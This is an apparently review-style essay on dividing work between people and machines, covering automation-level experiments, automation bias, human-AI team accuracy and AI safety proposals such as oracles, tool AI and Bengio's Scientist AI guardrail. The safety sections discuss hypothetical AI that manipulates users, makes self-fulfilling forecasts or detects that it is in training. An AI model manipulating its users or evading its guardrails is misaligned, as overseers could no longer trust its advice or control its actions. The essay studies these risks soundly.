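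But the result depends on what counts as good performance. The fewest boxes reached the centre under the rigid system and automated decision making. In the second of these, the person and the machine both proposed options. A designer who cares most about not missing boxes might therefore accept an arrangement that deals with fewer boxes overall.

Performance did not differ significantly whether the students, the computer or both chose the plan. Contrary to what Bainbridge's argument suggests, students understood the state of the game better when the computer chose the plan or shared the choice, probably because they had more time to look at the screen.

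The results on recovery fit her argument better. Students coped better with a computer failure if they had been carrying out the plans themselves. Batch processing was one of the worst arrangements after a failure, although it had been one of the best while the computer worked. Kaber and Endsley think that students who had queued boxes in advance were concentrating on later moves and paid too little attention to what was happening at the time.

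Each of the 30 students did only four trials, so none could have tried all ten arrangements, and the comparisons rest on small groups. The students also had no long-practised skill to lose, so the experiment could test whether they lost track of the game, but not whether years of automation would make them worse at playing it.

### Switching the machine on and off

Adaptive automation, which changes how the work is divided while it is under way, might stop people from losing track of what is happening. Kaber tested it in his thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*. Thirty people played a similar game, with the computer's help available for anywhere from none to all of the time. Their performance and understanding of the game depended most on how the work was divided, and their workload depended most on how much of the time help was available.

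Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, compared help at different stages. Forty students, in five groups of eight, had to clear aircraft to land. They could see only a small part of the radar screen through a movable window, so they first had to find each aircraft. They then clicked once to make contact and again to give clearance. Four groups had a different kind of help:

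- For sensing, the computer moved the window around the screen.
- For analysis, it listed the aircraft with their speeds, distances and possible collisions.
- For decisions, it ranked the aircraft by urgency.
- For implementation, it gave clearance automatically after the first click.

The fifth group always worked without help. Everyone also had to keep a pointer on a gauge within its proper range. When a student's performance on the gauge fell well below his average in training, the experimenter took this as a sign of overload and turned the help on. When it rose well above that average, the help went off.

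Students cleared the largest share of aircraft when they had help with implementation, but the differences between the four kinds of help were only marginally significant. The comparison is also flawed because the groups with help in sensing and implementation had five aircraft on the screen at once, while the groups with help in analysis and decisions had six. The researchers chose these numbers to make the workloads similar, based on ratings by four people in a pilot study, but clearing a given share of five aircraft may still be easier than clearing the same share of six.

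Students with the list of aircraft did worse on the gauge when the list was on the screen, probably because they spent time reading it. The switching rule was based on the assumption that help would reduce their workload, but the list increased it. Likewise, a reservoir operator who is too busy to watch the gauges may not be helped by a program that gives him another table to read.

Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, ran a similar experiment with 40 beginners and varied who controlled the switching. People did better with help gathering information than with help deciding. They also did better when the computer suggested turning the help on than when it imposed the change. Clamann had expected suggestions to burden people who were already analysing or deciding, but found no sign of this.

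### Telling pilots what is wrong or what to do

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the two kinds of stall require different responses. In a wing stall, the pilot should normally lower the nose and add power. In a tail stall, the pilot should pull the nose up and undo the last change to the flaps. A pilot who confuses the two can make the stall worse.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested two displays meant to help pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. One helped with sensing by showing where the ice was, and left the pilot to choose what to do. The other recommended what to do. Nine commercial pilots used each display, and another nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice.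 The information was right 70% of the time.

Accurate information from either display helped the pilots, and inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no display. The harm was greater when the display told them what to do, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give the stall rates without separating the two displays:

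| Information | Approaches ending in a stall |
|---|---|
| No display | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

At 70% reliability, these rates give an average stall rate of 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39%, which is higher than the rate with no display. The displays would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. Even that may be too low, because pilots would probably trust a more reliable display more and check it less.

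Bragg and colleagues conclude that which display is better depends on the situation. A pilot who is about to stall may need an instruction, even one that might be wrong. If he has time to think, or if the wrong action would be disastrous, it is safer to show him where the ice is and let him choose.

### The dispute over automation that chooses

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As automation increases, people do better while it works and worse when it fails. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of them and Huiyang Li had reported it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

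The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did, and correlated that ranking with measures of people's results. A correlation of +1 would mean that every increase in automation raised the measure, and −1 that every increase lowered it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | 16 | +0.51 |
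| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the person | 12 | −0.24 |

The results for awareness and workload were close to the threshold of statistical significance. In some experiments, awareness rose as automation increased, contrary to the average result.

The most influential finding is that people seem to recover fairly well from a breakdown if a machine has only been sensing and analysing for them, but badly if it has also been choosing actions. Among six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between having the machine choose and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The reason may be that people who make the choices themselves have to keep track of the situation.

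However, the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both from the same Berlin research group, because the others did not measure how people performed by hand after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about professionals in real control rooms.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power plant. Eight crews carried out procedures by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it falls. The study found no effect on workload, and crews handled failures no worse with more automation.

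Wickens and colleagues raise five objections:

- A valve in the plant failed, while the computer system continued to work. A good assistant could be expected to help with that kind of failure.
- The test of awareness asked operators which measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved when automation was higher.
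- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure performance when everything worked, so it could not show a trade-off between good times and bad.

A calculation supports the objection about the number of crews, since a standard test comparing two conditions across eight crews would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four. Finding no significant difference after a failure is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The small number of crews does not explain the rise in awareness that the study did find, but the doubts about how it measured awareness apply to that result. Plant failures like the valve's are a large part of what operators have to deal with, so the result matters to designers even if it doesn't test what happens when the assistant itself fails.

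Jamieson and Skraaning, in a separate reply to Kaber, argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so researchers should be wary of using simple experiments to predict how people will perform in complex settings. That is a reason to run more studies with professionals. Wickens and colleagues agree that more are needed and accept that it is not yet known whether the effect applies to complex workplaces.

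Neither side's experiments lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's claim about lost skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting. But the study compared different patients at different times, without random assignment, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also explain some of the fall.

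### When a pair can beat its better member

The control-room experiments test what happens when the machine stops, whereas most research on AI advice tests whether a person with a working machine does better than either would alone. The pair can do better than its better member only if the person and the machine make different mistakes and the person can judge well enough when to defer to the machine.

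Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a machine answers 80 correctly. The person sees both answers and makes the final choice. When they agree, there is nothing to decide. When they disagree, one of them is right. How much they could gain depends on how their mistakes overlap:

| Overlap | Both right | Only the machine right | Only the person right | Neither right | Best possible score |
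|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person shares all the machine's mistakes | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Their mistakes are independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 94 |
| They never make the same mistake | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, the person has nothing to add. In the second, the person and the machine disagree on 38 questions, and the machine is right on 24 of them, or 63%. To do better than the machine, the person must therefore choose correctly in more than 63% of the disagreements. Choosing correctly in three-quarters of them gives 56 + 0.75 × 38 = 84.5 right answers. Tossing a coin gives 75, which is worse than always following the machine.

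A better machine makes this harder. If it answers 95 questions correctly and its mistakes are still independent of the person's, it is right in 89% of their disagreements. The person now has to be a much better judge of when the machine is wrong, even though his own answers are no worse than before.

### Advice from AI systems

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most used older systems than today's language models.

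In two experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone in one and better than either alone in the other. The first asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. If the people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, people chose the right answer in about 60% of the cases where the two disagreed, and they needed 69% to match the AI's overall accuracy. People who can barely recognise a fake review have little basis for recognising the AI's mistakes. In the second experiment, which involved identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

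The same pattern held more widely. People working with an AI performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people picked from a fixed set of answers, pairs did worse than their better member by 0.27 standard deviations. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better by 0.19. The difference between the two results is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work is easier to share. A writer can set the direction, take a paragraph from the machine and rewrite the rest, whereas someone classifying a review has to accept one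 answer or the other.

Only three of the experiments divided a task in advance, with some parts for the person and others for the AI. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence about people who receive a machine's answer and make the final choice, but it provides almost no evidence about giving each stage to whichever side does it better.

More recent trials with language models also show mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to plan treatment with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Those who used it scored 6.5 percentage points higher. But GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so the trial did not show that doctors improved on GPT-4's own performance.

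In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever method they would normally use at home. When the researchers did the sensing, by giving the models the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details when describing the problem and did not always take up a correct suggestion.

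The language models in these two trials date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions about a patient's symptoms. But a person working with a stronger model would not necessarily do better than that model alone, because the person would have fewer mistakes to correct and would find them harder to recognise.

### Following too much and too little

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that monitored the gauges and some without. The researchers told them that the gauges were completely reliable but the computer was not. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded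 correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

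| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. An employer who tested radiologists only with a reliable system could therefore miss differences in how well they perform when the system fails.

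Training in AI does not seem to be enough to keep people from being misled by a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All could consult advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers had put errors in the advice that half of them saw, on three of the six cases. That half scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The EU's AI Act requires the same freedom for people who oversee high-risk systems.

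People also do the opposite and reject good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a formula make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it forecast better than a person. They had seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in a formula more quickly than in a person who made similar ones.

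Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI's estimates. People gave the estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Under the best policy in the experiment, the AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the rest with the help of its estimates. Almost all the benefit came from the cases the AI decided alone rather than from showing people its estimates.

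How often people override a machine does not show whether they are accepting its wrong recommendations or rejecting its correct ones. Suppose a machine gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct, and a manager rejects 20. If those are the 20 wrong ones, he has judged every recommendation correctly. If they are all correct ones, he has rejected 20 correct recommendations and accepted all 20 wrong ones. An employer has to count separately how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones.

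The order of work may also matter. A person who sees the machine's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it, and so be more likely to repeat its mistakes. If he records his own answer first, he knows when the machine disagrees with him, but he may defend a wrong answer because he has committed to it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a program that reviewed their notes and decisions during a visit, using a language model from OpenAI, which took part in the study. The program showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found, and the clinician decided what to do. Doctors who reviewed a sample of records from the 39,849 visits found 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians with the program.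 The trial did not show a significant difference in how patients fared afterwards. Fitts and his colleagues recommended a similar arrangement in 1951, with people doing the work and machines monitoring them.

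## Restricting a machine to prediction or advice

In the Nairobi trial, the program could only warn the clinicians, who made every decision. Some AI safety researchers want a similar limit on machines that are much more capable than people. They worry less about mistakes than about a machine choosing actions to reach a goal that nobody meant to give it, when people might be unable to stop it. A machine that only answers questions seems safer, because people still decide what to do with the answers.

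### Oracles, tools and services

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the simplest version, an "oracle", which is an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. What the machine contributes to a decision depends on the question. "How likely is a storm?" calls for a prediction, and "How could we keep the town dry?" calls for proposals. "Which gate setting is best?" also leaves much of the choosing to the machine, unless the person supplies the weights. The researchers did not assume that an oracle would be safe. According to the *Oracle AI* entry on the online forum LessWrong, they discussed how to isolate it physically, whether it might manipulate its users and which questions people could safely ask.

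Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool calculates which action would most increase some quantity, then reports that action with its likely results and other actions that score well. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

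The engineer Eric Drexler divided the work further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected many specialised AI services instead of one general machine. For a large plan, some systems would propose options, others would evaluate them, and people would choose. Drexler argued that developers can train a system to give advice that works well when people follow it, without training the system to make them follow that advice.

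### How the Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has a more detailed proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates explanations of the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the explanations.

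An explanation's probability depends on how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Its starting weight halves with every extra bit of information needed to state it. The system multiplies this weight by the probability of the data under that explanation.

Suppose the water seeping from the dam has turned cloudy. Rain may have washed mud into the drains, or the dam may be eroding inside. The erosion explanation takes three more bits to state than the rain explanation, so its starting weight is one-eighth as large, but it makes the readings four times as probable.

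| Explanation | Starting weight | Probability of the readings | Product | Final probability | Chance that raising the water damages the dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 67% | 1% |
| Erosion | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 33% | 40% |

The inference machine estimates a 14% chance that raising the water would damage the dam. This is the average of the estimates under the two explanations, 1% and 40%, weighted by the explanations' final probabilities. A program that used only the more likely explanation would estimate 1%.

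The Scientist AI can also act as a guardrail that checks what another AI system does. Suppose that system proposes to raise the water, and the safety rule is not to damage the dam. The guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of the rule, estimates the probability that raising the water would break at least one of them, and blocks the proposal if the estimate is above a threshold, such as 5%. People write the rule and set the threshold, so they do this part of the choosing in advance.

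Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal version. They call the question-answering part the Predictor and surround it with ordinary code, the Scaffold, which decides whether to release each answer. The Scaffold asks the Predictor for the odds of harm with and without the answer:

Increase in risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

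If the increase reaches a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, gives an example. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold returns no prediction. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, an increase of 3.7 on the logarithmic scale.

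The formula assumes that withholding is the cautious option, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. At the reservoir, a guardrail that blocked every release to protect the farms would force the operator to hold the water, at an expected cost of 30. Small risks can also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raises the odds of harm by 1% and the effects multiply, the odds rise about 21,000-fold, even though every answer passes the check. Anyone who deploys the system would therefore have to work out how the risks of separate answers combine, and limit the total.

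The proposals leave different stages to the machine:

| Proposal | Sensing | Proposing | Predicting | Choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | people ask the question | machine, if the question calls for it | machine | people |
| Tool AI | people ask the question | machine | machine | people set the criterion and commit; the machine ranks |
| Separate services | either | some machines | other machines | people |
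| Scientist AI answering questions | people ask the question | people; the machine suggests explanations and experiments | machine | people |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | another AI system | another AI system | Scientist AI estimates harm | the other AI system, subject to a veto under limits that people set |

### What exists so far

Route planners are tools in Karnofsky's sense, and a chatbot is close to an oracle when its user only reads the answers. Language models predict events nearly as well as the best human forecasters.

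The Scientist AI is still mostly theory, and neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 paper reports a trained one. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to start with guardrails made from existing language models and later replace them with a system trained from scratch. They noted that researchers had tried the methods for generating explanations only on narrow subjects with short theories. The 2026 paper sets requirements for preparing the training data but has no finished algorithm for doing so, and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work.

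In an experiment by LawZero researchers, existing language models could detect when someone had masked part of their internal activity or added noise to it, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods make changes of this kind, so a model might be able to detect whether it is in training. The result matters for safety tests in general, but it does not show whether a Predictor would work.

### Can a predictor be free of aims?

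The main argument for these proposals is that a machine can forecast well without preferring any outcome. Bengio and colleagues hold that an agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals to be dangerous. They would limit the machine's ways to affect the world and remove its goals. Training a program only to give accurate probabilities creates no incentive to favour one answer over another, whereas counting some errors double during training would give it a preference.

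Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after the prediction is released. It also separates facts from claims, because a model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human aims. If an engineer writes that a dam is sound, the training data record only that the engineer wrote this. The Predictor has to estimate whether the dam is sound from all the evidence.

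The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of a specified harm too far even behind the guardrail:

Chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

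Nobody has measured C or R. To explain why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users only if its guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each. If each misjudgment has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and the real errors might well be related. For example, one false belief about how loneliness affects people could cause thousands of errors, and if that belief had a 1% chance, the harm would too. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

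LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also says that its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. A user could easily build such an agent by asking the Predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. The combined system would pursue the user's goal even if the Predictor had no goals of its own.

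The other argument for the proposals is that people would still supply the values. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would break a moral rule, but it assigns no weight to the rule. People have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

### Finding good plans requires ranking them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a machine cannot find good plans without ranking them, so a machine that proposes plans but does not carry them out must still rank them.

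A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has 10 to the power of 20 possible versions. If a tool shows the user only the best ten, the tool's criterion determines almost everything about the plan. By Ashby's measure, the tool has done about 63 bits of selection, and the user's choice among the ten adds 3.3.

A user can easily reject some bad results. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical machine that, when asked to prevent human suffering, suggests either killing everyone or curing all diseases. But a flood plan could rank highly because it relies on a barrier that will fail in 30 years, and a short summary might omit this. To decide which consequences to report, the tool needs some standard for what the user would want to know.

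One reply is that the user can change the criterion and run the search again, as a driver does by telling a route planner to avoid tolls after it suggests a toll road. Drexler's separate evaluators could also look for harms that the proposing system's criterion leaves out, but this helps only if the evaluators use different criteria or data.

Ranking plans also differs from trying to get one accepted. A route planner compares a huge number of routes, but its calculation doesn't depend on whether the driver follows its advice. Yudkowsky is right that a tool does a large part of the choosing, but it could do this without manipulating anyone.

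### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can influence events even if the machine that made it has no aims. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if its customers stay calm. If a published forecast is above 50%, customers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. A published forecast of either 20% or 99% would therefore be correct.

Training that rewarded accuracy after publication would favour the worse result. A correct forecast of probability p has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. Lower scores are better, so the program would score better by announcing the failure and so causing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a machine rewarded for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

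The Scientist AI's training leaves out this reward, but something must still choose between the forecasts of 20% and 99%. Bengio and colleagues assign this small choice to the Scaffold, code that people can inspect and that follows written criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests reporting a set of answers instead. When the estimates of harm also form a range, the paper's guardrail would use the top of the range, and could allow an action, refuse it or refer it to someone else.

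Sometimes no forecast stays correct after publication. Suppose a dam has an 80% chance of failing, but the council will repair it if the published forecast is above 50%, which reduces the chance to 5%. A forecast of 80% leads to repairs and proves too high, while a forecast of 5% leads to no repairs and proves too low. In such cases, the Scaffold can publish the forecast closest to the probability that results from publishing it. Here that is 50%, which leads to no repairs, so the chance of failure stays at 80% and the forecast is 30 points too low. The guardrail might allow this, since the dam is no more likely to fail than if the Scaffold had published nothing.

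A better question is how likely the dam is to fail if nobody reads the forecast. The answer is 80%, and the council repairs the dam. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose questions like this, in which the system is told to assume that someone deletes its answer immediately. The forecast then can't affect the imagined outcome, so only one answer is correct.

However, the imagined situation must be possible. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so it is undefined if B is impossible. If people read every forecast, a system that knows this could give any answer about an unread one without contradicting its data. Developers could avoid the problem by hiding a random 1% of forecasts and scoring only those. The hidden forecasts would help nobody, and the method would not suit urgent warnings. A forecast made this way also doesn't predict what will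 happen once people read it, which the council would need to know if the announcement might cause a panic.

### Advice that people cannot check

Leaving the choice to people protects them only if they can recognise bad advice. Even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Bad advice would be harder to recognise if it came from a machine that knew far more than any expert. If the machine had aims of its own, its advice could be as unreliable as the biased hydrologist's.

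Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to explain its answers in statements that people can question one at a time. The Predictor gives a probability for each statement, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplying these gives the probability that the whole argument is right. This can expose an argument that looks stronger than it is. A reader might accept every step of a ten-step argument if each has a 95% chance of being right, but the whole argument has only about a 60% chance.

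An explanation may still omit something that affects the answer. Researchers call the problem of getting a machine to report what it has learned "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. The Predictor might use patterns it cannot express in words. A council could also understand every step of an argument about erosion but be unable to test any of them. It would then make the final decision while relying on the machine's account of the facts.

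### Competition from machines that act

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will displace those that only advise. Waiting for human approval slows a machine down. An agent can also learn faster, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

Requiring a person to approve each step can cause long delays. If a machine needs 10 seconds for each of 200 steps, it finishes the task in 33 minutes without intervention. If a person spends five minutes approving each step, the task takes about 17 hours. A company that leaves out the approvals can do the work about 30 times faster, so its competitors have a strong reason to leave them out too.

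Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries pushes developers towards agents. They see global coordination as the only solution, but they dispute that research needs agents. A Scientist AI could suggest the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most, and people could carry them out. This answers part of Branwen's argument about learning, but not his argument about speed, because people would still run the experiments.

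By late 2026, the leading AI systems plan and carry out long tasks, writing programs and using other software. Atria Dawn's developers reported that people still make most of the final choices in some projects, but the companies that build the leading systems have not limited them to advice. LawZero now also studies how to build agents on top of its Predictor.

A guardrail fits this practice better than an oracle does. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent can install it, the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and other safeguards check the system independently. If five of the task's 200 steps are risky enough to also need a person's approval, the task takes about one hour instead of 17 hours.

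However, Bengio and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so its developers would have to match every advance in agents. A guardrail also does not find better actions to replace the ones it blocks.

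## Whether decisions come in separable stages

Designers who use oracles, shortlists or guardrails assume they can tell where one stage of a decision ends and the next begins. Some researchers who studied how people decide did not find stages with such clear boundaries. Others accept the stages as a description but think they are a poor basis for designing work with machines. AI agents raise a further problem because some may have no internal stages to divide.

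### Learning what matters by comparing options

The political scientist Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, he would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one was worth how much of another. He would then compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing government controls. A second administrator aims to keep prices level, considers perhaps a few other goals and ignores the rest. In this second method, setting goals and analysing actions are "closely intertwined", according to the summary in the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, so the official does not settle his values first.

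Lindblom's essay makes an argument without surveying officials, so it cannot show how often they work this way. But it raises a problem for any plan in which people state how much weight they give each goal and a machine applies those weights, because people may not have weights until they have compared real options.

Suppose a council cannot say how much a flooded farm matters. It compares two plans that differ only in that one floods three fewer farms and costs €600,000 more. If it picks the more expensive plan, it values saving a farm at €200,000 or more. If it later refuses to spend €600,000 to save two farms, it values saving each one at €300,000 or less. A computer could now settle a case where saving a farm costs €100,000, but not one where it costs €250,000. Even the first answer might be wrong if the farm were the last in the valley. The council has learned its weights by choosing,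 which is a problem for Yntema and Torgerson's plan to supply the standard first, but less of a problem for methods that infer weights from past choices.

### Decisions that turn back

*The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976) examines 25 large decisions for which the organisations had no ready-made procedure. Teams of management students gathered most of the material by interviewing people who had taken part in the decisions.

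*Strategic Decision Making* (Nickols, 2015) redraws the resulting model, which has three phases, identification, development and selection, and three kinds of interruption. An interruption can be internal, such as a dispute among managers about whether anything needs deciding, external, such as a regulator blocking the preferred plan, or a new option that turns up late. Any of these can send the organisation back to work that had seemed finished.

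The study is better evidence against a fixed order than against the stages themselves. Identification is close to sensing, development is mostly proposing, and selection includes choosing. The loops still matter to a designer. If the farmers refuse to leave and the reservoir operator needs another option, a program that lists the possible releases only once cannot help him. He has to be able to return to the program and enter what he has learned.

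In later work, Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) went further and questioned whether organisational decisions are identifiable results of processes that a researcher can isolate. Suppose the water has stood too high for ten years because each new operator copied the previous one. Nobody decided on that level, so there is no decision to divide. An observer could say that sensing failed, but only after judging that somebody ought to have made a decision.

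### Fire commanders who did not compare options

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 emergencies (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*). They expected the commanders to describe decisions they had found difficult, but few did. Each commander first told the whole story. The interviewers then built a timeline with him and asked what he had noticed and considered at each point where he could have acted differently. They identified 156 of these decision points, and the commanders had settled about 78% of them in under a minute.

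One fire, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain. The researchers counted it separately:

| How the officer arrived at the action | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 114 |
| Recalled one particular earlier case | 0 | 3 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out new options | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Officers compared options or worked out new ones at 55% of the decision points at the pumping station, but at only 13% of those elsewhere. The local firefighters had never faced anything like the pumping station fire, they had hours to think, and they usually decided in groups. One fire is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered, but it suggests that decisions are more likely to have separate stages when people have time and lack experience.

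In one of the other incidents, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed a mismatch, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together.

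The method has weaknesses. Eleven of the incidents were more than three years old. An officer also cannot report a comparison he made without being aware of it. The researchers did not formally check whether different people would classify the answers the same way. They also did not study whether the officers' decisions were correct, so the results describe how experienced people decide under pressure but do not show that this is the best way to decide.

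### Functions that need not be steps

One reply is that the stages are jobs to be done, in any order or combination. Kaliardos and Hansman (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, distinguish a function (what a system must do) from a process (how it does it), and many processes can serve one function. The officer in the burning house noticed something wrong, thought of leaving and decided to go, even if all this took him a second. In Klein's model of such decisions, a commander who has time also predicts, one option at a time, by imagining how the action would turn out. He looks for another option only if he foresees a problem.

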